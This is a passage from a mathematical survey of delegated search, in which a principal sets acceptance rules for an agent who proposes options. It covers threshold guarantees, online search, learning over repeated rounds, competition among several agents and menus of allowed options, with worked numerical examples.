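| Further assumptions | Acceptance rule | Guaranteed share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | x above a threshold, or at least equal to it | 1/2 |
| x and y are independent, and both are atomless | x above a threshold | 1 − 1/e, about 0.632 |
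| The same, and the principal observes y | x above a threshold θ(y) that depends on y | (1 − 6/n) × 0.745 |

A distribution is *atomless* if no single value has a positive probability, which rules out ties.

The first guarantee uses the median of the highest x as the threshold. The principal needs to know the distribution of x and the number of options, n, but nothing about the agent's preferences. The options can come from different distributions. Kleinberg and Kleinberg mention an organisation in which n employees each contribute one idea, and some tend to have better ideas than others.

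*Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* makes even weaker assumptions. Only the principal's values must be independent, while the agent's values may depend on all of hers and on one another. For instance, a manager could dislike a project more when a rival department's project is also available. The paper sets the threshold θ equal to the total expected excess over θ, Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]. Accepting every value of at least θ then secures half even when there are ties, so the principal doesn't have to work out whether the strict or the weak version of her rule is better.

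The second guarantee requires each option's value to the agent to be independent of its value to the principal. The agent's ranking then puts the principal's values in a random order, so the gambler's result for identically distributed values applies. Hajiaghayi and Shin summarise this as a guarantee for "the i.i.d. case", but having independent and identically distributed options is not enough. The options already meet that condition in the first part of the theorem, where no rule can guarantee more than half.

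Ties cause more trouble for the principal than for a gambler. A gambler can accept tied values at random and continue after rejecting one, but an agent whose proposal is refused cannot make another. The principal can avoid this problem if the options carry some irrelevant label, such as a serial number, and she announces in advance which labels she will accept.

The third guarantee comes from a rule that is stricter about options the agent likes more, as in Armstrong and Vickers's model. Let s be the probability that the agent would like a random option better than the one he proposes. The principal accepts the proposal if its x is in the top z(s)/n of the distribution, where z starts at 0 and satisfies

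dz/ds = 1 + z + βeᶻ,

with the constant β chosen so that z(1) = n. When n is large, β is about 0.342.

Suppose n = 100. If the agent prefers only 10% of options to his proposal, the proposal has to be in the principal's top 0.14%. If he prefers half of the options to it, it has to be in her top 1%, and if he prefers 90% of them, it has to be in her top 3%. She accepts the option he likes least whatever it is worth to her, just as a gambler takes the last offer.

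The factor 1 − 6/n comes from approximations in the proof, and it makes the third guarantee weak when there are few options. The guarantee exceeds 1/2 only when n is at least 19, and 1 − 1/e only when n is at least 40. The rule may perform better than this, but for smaller n a plain threshold gives the principal a stronger guarantee.

### Why no rule can guarantee more

The safe and ambitious projects show why the first guarantee can't be better than half. Suppose their values stay the same, but the ambitious project is available with probability 1/10 instead of 1/2. If the principal accepts only the ambitious project, she expects 1/10 × 10 = 1. If she accepts the safe one, she also gets 1, whether or not she also accepts the ambitious one. The benchmark is 1/10 × 10 + 9/10 × 1 = 1.9, so the best deterministic rule achieves about 53% of it. As in Bechtel and Dughmi's two cases, the share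 falls towards half as the ambitious project becomes rarer and proportionally more valuable.

The principal can tell the two projects in this example apart, whereas Kleinberg and Kleinberg's agent draws all his options from one distribution. Their Proposition 1 adapts the example to that setting. Each of the n draws is an ambitious option with probability 1/(nH), where H is very large, and otherwise a safe one. A safe option is worth about 1 to the principal and between 2 and 3 to the agent. An ambitious option is worth about H to the principal and between 0 and 1 to the agent. The probability of drawing at least one ambitious option is close to 1/H, so the benchmark is close to 2.

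The principal could try to do better by accepting only some of the safe options. Let p be the probability that a single draw is a safe option she accepts. The agent proposes an ambitious option only if he has no acceptable safe one, so her expected payoff is approximately

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The bracket is her payoff from safe options, and the other term on the left is her payoff from ambitious ones. The best choice, p = 1/n, gives her 1.25 when the agent draws two options, 1.04 when he draws ten and 1.004 when he draws a hundred. Observing y does not help her, because she can already tell the two kinds of option apart by their value to her.

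The other two guarantees are also the best possible for their assumptions. For the second, Kleinberg and Kleinberg use a distribution in which nearly all options are worth about 1 to the principal and a few are worth vastly more. The rare ones add about 1.39 to the benchmark, for a total of 2.39. If she accepts all the rare options and enough of the common ones for the agent to find φ acceptable options on average, she expects

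(1 − e^(−φ)) × (1 + 1.39/φ)

when n is large. The first factor is the probability that he has anything to propose, and the second is the average value of what he proposes. Her best choice is φ = 1, which gives 1.51, or 1 − 1/e of the benchmark. If she accepts fewer common options, he has nothing to propose too often. If she accepts more, he is too likely to propose a common option when he also has a rare one.

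The limit on the third guarantee follows from reversing the translation. Suppose an acceptance set could guarantee more than 0.745 of the benchmark whenever x and y are independent. A gambler could then generate n values of y, sort them from highest to lowest, and attach them to the offers as they arrive. By taking the first pair in the acceptance set, the gambler would beat the limit that Kertz proved for identically distributed values, which is impossible.

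### Five options and three kinds of agent

Suppose the agent draws five options and each option's x, like each of the gambler's five offers, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The benchmark is again 0.833, and the median threshold is again 0.871.

How much she earns depends on the agent's taste. An opposed agent proposes the acceptable option with the lowest x. With a threshold of θ, her expected payoff from him is

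θ + 1/6 − θ⁵ − θ⁶/6.

If his taste is independent of x, his proposal is an average acceptable option. He has one with probability 1 − θ⁵, and she expects

(1 − θ⁵)(1 + θ)/2.

An aligned agent shares her ranking and always proposes her favourite if she would accept it.

| Threshold on x | Opposed agent | Independent taste | Aligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept anything) | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
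| 0.585 | 0.676 | 0.738 | 0.800 |
| 0.649 | 0.688 | 0.730 | 0.771 |
| Median, 0.871 | 0.465 | 0.468 | 0.471 |

With the median threshold, the principal gets nearly the same payoff from all three agents. Half the time nothing passes, and when something does, it is worth between 0.871 and 1, so the agent's choice hardly matters. With an opposed agent, the rule raises her payoff from 0.167 to 0.465. If the agent's taste is independent of hers, however, the rule gives her 0.468, less than the 0.5 she would get by accepting anything.

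The median threshold therefore protects her against a hostile agent, but it lowers her payoff when the agent turns out to be harmless. In this example she also gives up more than she needs to, because she would earn more with a threshold of 0.585 or 0.649 than with the median, whichever of the three agents she faces.

She can find a better threshold without knowing the agent's taste. For any threshold, the opposed agent is the worst she could face, so she can choose the threshold that does best against him. That threshold is 0.649, and it guarantees her 0.688, or 83% of the benchmark. By the theorem, a threshold chosen this way guarantees at least half the benchmark for every distribution, and much more for many.

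If the principal knows that the agent's taste is independent of hers, she should lower the threshold to 0.585, which gives her 0.738. If she can also observe y, the best rule gives her 0.757. This rule requires x to be at least 0.717 for the options he likes most and 0.591 for those in the middle of his ranking, and sets no minimum for those he likes least. A gambler who uses falling thresholds gets slightly more, 0.775, by knowing how many offers are left.

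A principal who knows the details of her case could also use an algorithm to find a good rule. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (2025) gives one for a related problem, in which the principal chooses which actions to allow and the agent values each action at its value to her plus a bias. With accuracy setting M, the algorithm comes within a factor of 1 − O(log M/M) of the best set of allowed actions, so the guarantee improves as M grows. For any fixed M, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

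### Objections to the benchmark

Kleinberg and Kleinberg want to know how much the principal gives up by delegating, so they compare her result with what she would get by searching herself, even though she delegates because she cannot search. Earlier research mostly looked for the best acceptance set, which shows what she should do but not how much she has lost. Kleinberg and Kleinberg liken their benchmark to the one used in studies of the *price of anarchy*, which compare what self-interested people achieve, for example when each driver picks the fastest route, with what would be best for society.

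The shortfall from the benchmark combines the loss from the agent's hidden information with any loss from a badly chosen rule. When the ambitious project is available with probability 1/10, the principal gets 53% of the benchmark and no deterministic rule would give her more, so the whole shortfall comes from the agent's hidden information. Still, no acceptance set can earn more than the benchmark, so a threshold that secures half of the benchmark also earns at least half as much as the best acceptance set.

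In some other versions of the problem, no rule can secure a fixed share of the benchmark. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe one in which the principal must decide which options to allow without ever seeing their values. In such cases, researchers compare rules with the best one available to her.

The percentage also depends on the baseline, which in the theorem is the status quo. If the status quo is already worth 100 to the principal and that value is included, the same example gives her 101 out of a possible 101.9, or 99%. The loss is 0.9 either way, and how serious it is depends on how much 0.9 matters to her.

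Guo and Shmaya measure regret rather than percentages. Because their approach needs no prior, it suits a principal facing a kind of decision for the first time. When the agent can propose only one project, their best rule is to approve it for certain if it is worth enough to the principal, and otherwise to approve it with a probability that falls as its value to the agent rises.

Minimising the worst regret has its own drawback, because it ignores how likely the worst case is. If the principal in the example accepts either project, her worst regret is 9, when both are available. If she accepts only the ambitious one, her worst regret is 1, when only the safe one is available. To minimise her worst regret, she would therefore accept only the ambitious project, however rarely it is available. If it were available one time in a thousand, she would earn 0.01 on average under that rule and 1 by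 accepting either.

Another objection is that worst-case factors are a poor guide to ordinary cases. The example with five options supports this, because the median threshold can do worse there than no rule at all. Kleinberg and Kleinberg mainly use their result to argue that delegation is robust, because the principal can limit her loss however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers. They also stress that a threshold is far simpler than many of the optimal rules economists have found. Both points are sound, but neither makes the median threshold a good choice for a principal who can calculate a better one.

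### When the agent has to search online

The guarantee depends on the agent seeing all his options before he proposes one. Braun and colleagues study an agent who sees one option per round and has to propose it or let it go before he sees the next. He can make only one proposal, and the search ends when the principal accepts or refuses it. She announces in advance what she will accept in each round. A financial adviser may be in this position if good investments appear at short notice and expire quickly.

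One of their examples has two rounds:

| Round | Probability | Value to the principal | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 16 |

If the principal searched for herself, she would take the 8 if it appeared and wait for the 4 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5. If she is willing to accept the option worth 16 to the agent, he always waits for the second round, because a one-in-four chance of 16 is worth more to him than a certain 3. She then gets at most 4.

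Her best rule accepts only the 8 in the first round and the option worth 2 to the agent in the second. Waiting is then worth at most 1.5 to him, so he proposes the 8 when he sees it, and she expects 4.25. This rule requires her to refuse an option worth 4 to her only because the agent values it too highly.

With more rounds the loss can be much larger. Braun and colleagues prove that the principal can always secure at least 1/n of what she would expect from searching for herself, and that in the worst case she cannot secure more than a constant multiple of 1/n. She can easily reach the lower bound by accepting anything in the round with the highest expected x and nothing in any other. The agent then has no reason to propose earlier or later. The highest of n values is never more than their sum, so the best single round gives her at least 1/n of the benchmark.

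In the worst case, the agent always has a reason to wait. Each round's option is worth 1 to the principal with probability 1/n and otherwise worth nothing. Independently, its value to the agent is drawn from n equally likely levels, each n⁴ times the one below. If the principal searched for herself, she would find an option worth 1 with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is at least 63%.

Suppose the agent sees an acceptable option, but the principal would also accept a higher level in some later round. The chance that the later round brings such an option, worth 1 to the principal, is only 1/n². But the agent would value it at least n⁴ times as much as the option he has now, so he waits. The principal can prevent this only by refusing the higher levels in later rounds, and then she loses those options too.

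A combination of round and level that she accepts therefore leads to a proposal only if she accepts no combination that is both later and higher. At most 2n − 1 of the n² combinations can meet this condition at once. Each yields an option worth 1 to her with probability 1/n², so a deterministic rule earns her at most (2n − 1)/n². With ten rounds this is 0.19, compared with 0.65 if she searched for herself, and with a hundred rounds it is about 0.02, compared with 0.63. Accepting proposals at random cannot change the result by more than a constant factor.

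The proof for an agent who sees every option fails at one step when the agent searches online. That step requires the principal to receive at least θ whenever any option passes the threshold, which holds if the agent sees everything because he never walks away from all his acceptable options. An agent who searches online may let several acceptable options lapse while he waits for one he likes better, and then finish with nothing, so the principal can lose from a gamble the agent took for his own benefit.

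The principal's loss shrinks if the agent can see ahead. When he knows the options in the next k rounds, she can restrict him to the best block of k + 1 rounds. Because he sees the whole block before he has to act, the half guarantee applies within it, and she secures a share proportional to k/n.

Allowing k proposals has a similar effect. The principal can announce that she will end the search if the agent misses a proposal in even one of k chosen rounds. He must then show her every option in those rounds, and she can apply a stopping rule herself. If he may make n proposals, she is in effect searching online through him, and the prophet inequality gives her at least half of the benchmark.

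The worst case also depends on extreme differences in the agent's possible values. With ten rounds, his highest value is 10³⁶ times his lowest. Braun and colleagues therefore derive bounds in terms of α, the ratio between his highest and lowest possible values. If the principal observes y when he makes a proposal, she can secure a share of the order of log log α / log α for any number of rounds, and this is the best possible order. She groups her best options by their value to the agent and accepts only options from one group, chosen so that he gains nothing by waiting for another option in it.

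They obtain another bound from β, the number of different values an option can have for the agent. If the principal accepts only options that have one particular value for the agent, he has no reason to prefer one acceptable option to another. She picks the value that is best for her and secures at least 1/(8β) of the benchmark. An agency that earns one of three fixed fees for each placement would have β = 3, so the principal would be guaranteed at least 1/24 of the benchmark, which is small but does not fall as the number of candidates grows.

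In online search, knowing the agent's values matters far more than it does when he sees everything at once. A principal who never learns y can secure only a share on the order of 1/α. She does this by accepting so few options that another acceptable one is unlikely to appear, so waiting is not worthwhile even for an agent who could gain α times as much. If she knows the distribution of y but does not observe y in the proposal, the best share is 1/√α, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound based on β no longer applies in either case, because she cannot restrict the agent to options that he values equally.

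## What the principal must know beforehand

To secure half of the benchmark, the principal needs to know the distribution of x and the number n of options the agent examines. She does not need to know how much he values the options or how his values correlate with hers. Knowing that x and y are independent improves her guarantee, and observing y as well can improve it further.

### What a wrong guess about n costs

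Suppose the principal expects the agent to draw five options, each with a value to her drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sets the median threshold of 0.871. If he examines only one option, it passes 13% of the time, and her expected payoff is (1 − 0.871²)/2, or about 0.121. Her expected payoff from accepting any proposal would have been 0.5.

The table extends this to other numbers of options. It assumes an opposed agent, against whom the best threshold is 0.649 when n is five.

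| Options actually examined | Accept anything | Threshold 0.649 | Threshold 0.871 | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.121 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.470 | 0.226 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.688 | 0.465 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.909 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.980 |

With only one or two options, the median threshold for five secures 24% or 34% of the benchmark, respectively, so the guarantee of half the benchmark fails. Underestimating the number of options does little harm in this example, because no option is worth more than 1 and anything above 0.871 is close to the best. It can do great harm when a few options are worth far more than the rest, because a threshold meant for a short search then lets a diligent agent get a mediocre option accepted.

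The principal can't solve this by asking the agent how hard he searched. She would set a stricter threshold for a larger n, so he has a reason to understate n.

### Is effort more important than preferences?

Kleinberg and Kleinberg remark that their rule uses n but not y, which suggests that knowing how much effort the agent has spent matters more than knowing how good the proposal is for him. The five-option example supports this. A principal who wrongly believes that the agent's taste is independent of hers chooses a threshold of 0.585. Against an opposed agent, she then gets 0.676 instead of the 0.688 she would get with the right threshold. This loss is less than 2%, far smaller than the loss from a bad error about n.

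But the remark is about what the principal can guarantee, and in a particular case the agent's preferences can matter a great deal. When the ambitious project is rare and very valuable, and the agent prefers the safe one, she gets about half of the benchmark. If she knew he shared her ranking, she could accept anything and get all of it. The remark also doesn't apply to an agent who searches online, because the principal then needs information about y to stop him from waiting.

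### When the number of options is random

In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the principal knows only the probability of each possible number of projects. She can still work out her best rule, as in their Poisson example, but they don't compare her payoff with the full-information benchmark.

The half guarantee still holds when the number of projects is Poisson. Such a number arises when there are very many potential projects and each exists with a small probability, independently of the others. The principal can count a project that doesn't exist as an option worth 0. The number of potential projects is then fixed, and their values are independent, as the proof requires.

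The guarantee can fail with other distributions of n. Suppose an option is usually worth 1 to the principal, but is worth 10 with probability 1/100 and 100 with probability 1/100,000. The agent, who is again opposed to her, examines one option 90% of the time, a thousand options 9% of the time and a million options 1% of the time.

| What the principal accepts | Expected value to her |
|---|---|
| Anything | 1.08 |
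| Options worth at least 10 | 1.09 |
| Only options worth 100 | 1.09 |
| The right threshold for each n, if she knew n | 2.88 |
| *Full-information benchmark* | 2.96 |

The best threshold gives the principal only 37% of the benchmark, even though she knows every probability. Each threshold works well for one length of search and badly for the other two. Adding longer, rarer searches and correspondingly rarer, more valuable options pushes the share towards zero. This example supports Kleinberg and Kleinberg's remark more strongly than their own argument does, because knowing n would raise what the principal gets from 1.09 to 2.88.

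### Why no rule works without a prior

A principal who knows nothing about the probabilities is even worse off. Suppose the safe project is worth 1 to her and 2 to the agent, as before. The ambitious project is worth H to her and 1 to him, and is available with probability p. She knows neither p nor H.

Suppose a deterministic rule guaranteed the principal a fraction c > 0 of the benchmark for every p and H. The rule must either accept the safe project or refuse it.

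- If it accepts the safe project, the agent always proposes that one and she gets 1. Let p = 1/2 and H = 4/c. The benchmark is then more than 2/c, and a fraction c of it is more than 2.
- If it refuses the safe project, she gets at most pH. Let H = 10 and p = c/20. She then gets at most c/2, while the benchmark is more than 1.

Either way the rule falls short of c, so no such rule exists.

The principal doesn't need a precise prior to avoid this. With the two projects in the example, her best rule is to refuse the safe project when pH is above 1 and to accept it otherwise. If her estimate of pH is wrong by a factor of k, she gets at least 1/k of what the best rule would have given her. For instance, if she thinks pH is 2 when it is really 0.5, she refuses the safe project and gets 0.5 instead of 1.

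The principal can also manage without a prior here by tossing a fair coin, before the agent proposes anything, to decide whether to accept every project or only those worth more than 1. Her expected payoff is then ½ + ½pH, which is at least half of the benchmark for every p and H. Randomizing can't improve on the best single acceptance set when she has a prior, but it protects her against choosing the wrong set when she doesn't.

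The coin works because she knows there are only two kinds of project and what the worse kind is worth. Suppose instead that projects may be worth 1, 100, 10,000 and so on, through K levels, and that the agent always prefers the worse ones. In case j he has one project at every level up to j. She gets more than a hundredth of the benchmark only if j is the lowest level she accepts. However she randomises over acceptance sets, some level j is the lowest accepted with probability at most 1/K, so her share in case j is at most 1/K + 1/100. With more levels and wider gaps between them, the share falls towards zero. Hajiaghayi and Shin state more generally that no mechanism with a single agent can approximate the benchmark if it ignores the prior.

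Guo and Shmaya's rules need no prior because they limit an absolute loss on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than guaranteeing a percentage. Shin (2026), in *Algorithmic Delegation*, notes that a principal who wants a percentage guarantee must in practice learn the distribution, unless she can turn to several agents instead.

### Learning over repeated rounds

*Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal who deals with the same agent for T rounds. Its example is a client who regularly hires through an online labour platform. The platform knows its workers and may recommend fast ones over good ones, because fast workers are soon free for other jobs. The client can demand certain qualifications, but at first doesn't know who is available.

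In each round the principal announces an acceptance set and sees only what the agent proposes. Her *regret* is how far she falls short in total of the best fixed rule, assuming the agent would respond to that rule one round at a time. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, her average loss per round approaches zero.

In the easiest case, the options are the same in every round and the agent is *myopic*, meaning he ignores how his proposal will affect later rounds. The principal begins by accepting anything. After each proposal, she accepts only something better, until the agent proposes nothing. From then on, she accepts the last proposal she received.

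With a safe project worth 1 and an ambitious one worth 10, the principal gets 1 in the first round, 10 in the second and nothing in the third, when she asks for more than 10. After that she gets 10 every round. Her total regret is 9 + 10 = 19, however long the relationship lasts. With K options she needs at most about K such rounds. A second method, borrowed from the problem of a seller searching for the highest price a buyer will pay, has regret of order log log T over T rounds, where log log T is about 2.6 for a million rounds.

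If the values are drawn afresh in each round, the best option can change from round to round. The principal instead tries out a small number of thresholds, about (T/log T)^(1/4) of them, and gradually favours those that have given her the highest payoffs. With 10,000 rounds, that is about six thresholds. Her regret is of order √(T log T), provided that one threshold is clearly the best and her payoff falls off smoothly on either side of it. This regret is measured against the best threshold, not against the full-information benchmark. In the long run she is therefore guaranteed about half of the benchmark if the options in each round are independent, and no fixed share if they are not.

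A farsighted agent is harder for the principal to learn from, because he can hide good options to keep her standards low. Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare two cases. In one, the agent has a single option, worth 1/2 to the principal and 1 to him. In the other, he also has an option worth 1 to the principal and only a small amount ε to him.

To keep her regret low in the first case, she must accept the mediocre option in most rounds, say at least two-thirds. To keep it low in the second, she must get the better option in at least two-thirds of rounds, which leaves the agent with at most (2/3)εT + T/3. But he can behave as if he had only the mediocre option and collect at least 2T/3. He prefers this whenever ε is below 1/2, so she can't keep her regret low in both cases.

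She can learn from him if he is impatient. Suppose he discounts each round by a factor γ. The principal commits to wait D rounds before she uses anything she learns, with

D = T_γ log(T_γ/ε), where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ).

Whatever he gains later by misleading her today is then worth less than ε to him now. If γ = 0.9 and every option is worth more than 0.1 to him, a delay of 47 rounds is enough to make him propose something whenever he has an acceptable option. With fixed options, her regret is then at most of order K T_γ log(T_γ/y_min), where y_min is the least any option is worth to him, and this bound doesn't grow with T.

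The principal has to know y_min to choose the delay, so she still needs prior knowledge, though of a different kind. But if the better option may be worth as little as e^(−T) to the agent, he loses almost nothing by hiding it, and every learning method has regret proportional to T. For values that change from round to round, Hajiaghayi and colleagues recover the √(T log T) rate against a discounting agent, but they also assume that two options that differ in value to the principal differ enough in value to the agent.

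### Using one past search

A principal who deals with the agent only once may still have data from earlier searches. Suppose she has one past value from each option's distribution and uses the highest as her threshold. This guarantees her at least half of the benchmark with any agent who values every option, even if she knows none of the distributions.

To see why, assume there are no ties and list the past and current values together from highest to lowest, as w₁, w₂ and so on. Each option contributes two values, and either is equally likely to be the past one. Let j be the first position whose value belongs to an option that already appears higher in the list. Each value above that position is equally likely to be past or current, independently of the others above it.

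- The highest current value is wᵢ with probability 1/2ⁱ for each i below j, and otherwise it is wⱼ. The benchmark, given the list, is therefore w₁/2 + w₂/4 + … + wⱼ₋₁/2ʲ⁻¹ + wⱼ/2ʲ⁻¹.
- If the top i values are all current and the next is past, the threshold lies just below wᵢ, and the principal gets at least wᵢ whatever the agent proposes. She therefore expects at least w₁/4 + w₂/8 + … + wⱼ₋₂/2ʲ⁻¹ + wⱼ₋₁/2ʲ⁻¹.

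The second amount exceeds half of the first by (wⱼ₋₁ − wⱼ)/2ʲ, which is never negative.

In the example with five options between 0 and 1, this rule gives the principal 0.424 against an opposed agent, just over half the benchmark of 0.833. The median would give her 0.465 and the best threshold 0.688, so a single past search is enough for the guarantee but not much more. She can break ties at random. In the example with the safe and ambitious projects, if a past search turned up only the safe project, she tosses a coin to decide whether to accept the safe project now.

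Newer results cover a gambler who may keep several items, subject to a constraint called a matroid, but not all of these results carry over to delegation. *As Easy as Rank One* (2026) guarantees half from one sample per item if the order of arrival is fixed independently of the samples and the values. An agent who ranks options by y may violate that condition, since y can depend on x. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* cites a September 2026 preprint from OpenAI that guarantees some constant share from one sample even against an almighty adversary. Such a result gives an acceptance rule if the gambler's method is greedy, meaning that it fixes its tests in advance and takes every item that passes them. The guarantee for delegation in *Optimal Matroid Prophets* itself still assumes that the principal knows the distributions.

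The main difficulty is getting the right data, because a principal's files usually contain only what agents proposed, and agents chose those proposals to suit themselves. If she has always accepted the safe project, her records contain only safe projects, however often an ambitious one was available. She needs a complete list of the options found in at least one earlier search, perhaps from an audit or an independent consultant, and that search must have been about as long as the one she is delegating now.

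### Asking several agents

Competition among agents can make up for the principal's lack of a prior. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) studies a model in which each agent proposes one option. The principal adopts the one she likes best, and only the agent who proposed it gets anything. A funder choosing among researchers' proposals is in roughly this position.

Suppose first that the agents know one another's options but the principal knows none of them. One agent has the safe project, worth 1 to the principal, and the ambitious one, worth 10. A rival has a project worth 8 to her. The first agent prefers the safe project, but it would lose to the rival's, so he proposes the ambitious one. In general, the winner must offer the principal at least as much as any other agent's best option. She is therefore guaranteed at least the value of the second-best agent's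 best option, without needing a threshold or a prior.

The way the principal breaks ties can affect which projects agents propose. Suppose two agents each have a safe project, worth 1 to her and 2 to himself, and an ambitious one, worth 10 to her and 0.9 to himself. If she breaks ties by tossing a coin, both may propose the safe project, since each prefers a half chance of 2 to a certain 0.9. If she announces a fixed order, the agent who would lose the tie switches to the ambitious project, and the other has to propose his ambitious project too.

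Her loss depends on the gap between the best agent and the runner-up. Hajiaghayi and colleagues assume *symmetric* agents, who have equally many options drawn from the same distribution. They suggest a funder could come close to this by shortlisting researchers with similar publication records. If values lie between 0 and L, the expected gap among m agents is at most L(1 − 1/m)^(m−1), which is L/2 for two agents and falls towards 0.37L as m grows. This bound is on the absolute loss, so it guarantees her nothing when the best option is usually worth less than the bound.

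For many distributions the gap is much smaller. If each agent has five options uniform between 0 and 1, two agents guarantee the principal 0.758 on average, out of a possible 0.909. Ten agents guarantee her 0.959 out of 0.980.

Without symmetry, the guarantee no longer holds. One agent may be so much better than the others that even his worst option beats all of theirs. He then has no real competition, so the principal is in the same position as with a single agent and no prior.

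The guarantee also depends on each agent knowing the others' options. If he knows only their distribution, he may propose an option that suits him and hope that his rivals have nothing better. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct a case in which the agents' interests are so opposed to the principal's that, in equilibrium, each proposes the option she likes least. With two agents and 100 uniform options each, she gets about 0.015 on average instead of 0.995.

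A more hopeful result covers uniform values when x and y are independent. If every agent proposes the principal's favourite among his options, she gets the whole benchmark, and with many agents none of them can raise his own expected payoff by more than about 0.39 by deviating. This bound is weak reassurance, because each of m symmetric agents wins with probability at most 1/m and gets at most 1 when he does, so with three or more agents no one could gain as much as 0.39 anyway.

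A principal who does know the distributions can use several agents to get closer to the benchmark. Bechtel and Dughmi (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, prove that with m agents whose sets of options are identically distributed, a threshold guarantees the principal a 1 − O(ln m/m) share of the benchmark. The options within each set can follow any distributions, which need not be the same. No rule can do better than 1 − Ω(1/m) in general.

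Adapting the single-agent argument shows where this comes from. Suppose there are no ties, and the threshold θ is set so that each of the m agents has an acceptable option with probability q = ln m/m. The probability that no agent has one is then at most 1/m. Otherwise, the principal gets at least θ, and she gets the best option of all unless its owner has another acceptable option that he prefers, which happens with probability at most q. With at least three agents, her share is therefore at least 1 − ln m/m, or 77% with ten agents and 95% with a hundred.

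Bechtel and Dughmi find that the worst-case guarantee is the same even if the agents, instead of trying to outbid one another, try to do the principal as much harm as they can while keeping some chance of winning. The principal gains because the options are spread over many agents, and each can hide only his own. If one agent may hold every option of any value, she can again secure no more than half.

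## When the principal cannot freely check a proposal

Every threshold rule so far relies on the principal learning what a proposal is worth to her before she accepts it. If she has only the agent's word, a minimum value excludes nothing, because he can describe any option as good enough. In the example with five options worth between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.649 gave her 0.688 on average, even against an agent with opposed tastes. If she has to believe him, he proposes the worst of the five and tells her it is worth 0.7, and her average falls to 0.167. She would do better picking an option at random, which gives her 0.5 on average.

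Hajiaghayi and Shin give the usual defence of the assumption: a lie may come to light once the principal carries out the option, or may damage the agent's reputation. Both reasons require the agent to have something to lose later. They are weaker when the two parties deal only once, or when checking is expensive, as it often is for government policy. A principal in that position can decide in advance which options to allow, or pay to inspect what the agent proposes.

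### Menus of allowed options

In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study a principal who never checks anything. She faces n known options. Option i is worth xᵢ ≥ 0 to her and yᵢ = xᵢ + bᵢ to the agent. She knows the bias bᵢ and the distribution of xᵢ, but only the agent sees xᵢ itself. She announces a *menu*, the set of options she allows, and he picks his favourite from it. As with Holmström's delegation sets, she would gain nothing from a more elaborate deterministic procedure.

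The principal and the agent in this model both gain when an option turns out better than expected, and they disagree only about things the principal knows in advance, such as the price. In one of the paper's examples, a firm buys equipment for a specialist, who knows the quality of each brand but does not pay for the equipment. The firm's payoff is quality minus price and the specialist's is quality alone, so his bias towards each brand equals its price.

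Suppose a manager has to choose between two machines. The premium one suits the work with probability 1/4, and only the operator knows whether it does.

| Machine | Price | Quality | Value to the manager | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Premium, if it suits the work | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Premium, if it does not | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the manager allows both machines, the operator always takes the premium one, and the manager expects ¼ × 20 = 5. If she allows only the basic one, she gets 4. The full-information benchmark is ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 4 = 8. If she could check a machine's value before buying, she could reach this benchmark by accepting any machine worth at least 4 to her. The operator would then ask for the premium machine when it suited the work and for the basic one otherwise.

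A smaller bias would also solve the manager's problem. If the premium machine's price and quality were both 18 lower, its value to her would be unchanged, but the operator would get only 12 from an unsuitable premium machine and would choose the basic one in that case. The manager could then allow both machines and get the full 8.

### Why the best menu can be far below the benchmark

Khodabakhsh and colleagues give an example in which the agent's knowledge is useless to the principal. Each of n options is worth just under 1 to her with probability 1/n, and otherwise nothing. The agent's bias towards option i is i. The biases differ by at least 1 and the values by less than 1, so the agent takes the highest-numbered option on the menu whatever it is worth to her. Every menu therefore gives her about 1/n on average, or 0.01 with a hundred options. The benchmark is about 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which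 is always at least 0.63.

If the principal could check proposals, she would get the whole benchmark here by refusing worthless options. Without checking, she can guarantee at most a share of order 1/n, which she can secure by allowing only the option with the highest expected value.

Khodabakhsh and colleagues therefore compare simple menus with the best possible menu, which is a weaker standard than the benchmark. In the example with a hundred options, a principal guaranteed one third of the best menu's payoff would be guaranteed only about 0.5% of the benchmark.

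Thirty options allow more than a billion menus, and Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. They turn each number into an option and add one more option, which is worth a huge amount half the time and nothing otherwise.

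Allowing the number options helps the principal when the huge option is worthless, but the agent occasionally picks one of them instead of the huge option when the huge option is valuable. Khodabakhsh and colleagues choose the probabilities so that, apart from a constant and some negligible terms, the principal's payoff is proportional to the sum of the numbers on the menu times the sum of those left off it. This product is largest when the two sums are equal, so a method for finding the best menu would also solve the partition problem.

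### Capping the bias

A simpler policy is to allow every option whose bias is at most some cap t. For the operator's machines, the cap is a budget. In another of the paper's examples, a health service uses a price cap to keep doctors from choosing the most expensive treatments. With n options, the principal has at most n different caps to compare and can easily find the best one.

| Assumptions | What the best cap secures, as a share of the best menu's payoff |
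|---|---|
| Independent values, and the agent has no outside option or one of fixed value | At least 1/3 |
| Independent values, and an outside option of random value | At least 1/n, and at least a share of order log log ρ / log ρ |
| Correlated values | A share of order 1/log(1/p) |

An *outside option* is something the agent can do that the principal cannot forbid. In the table, ρ is the largest possible value of any option divided by the best menu's payoff, and p is the probability of the least likely combination of values.

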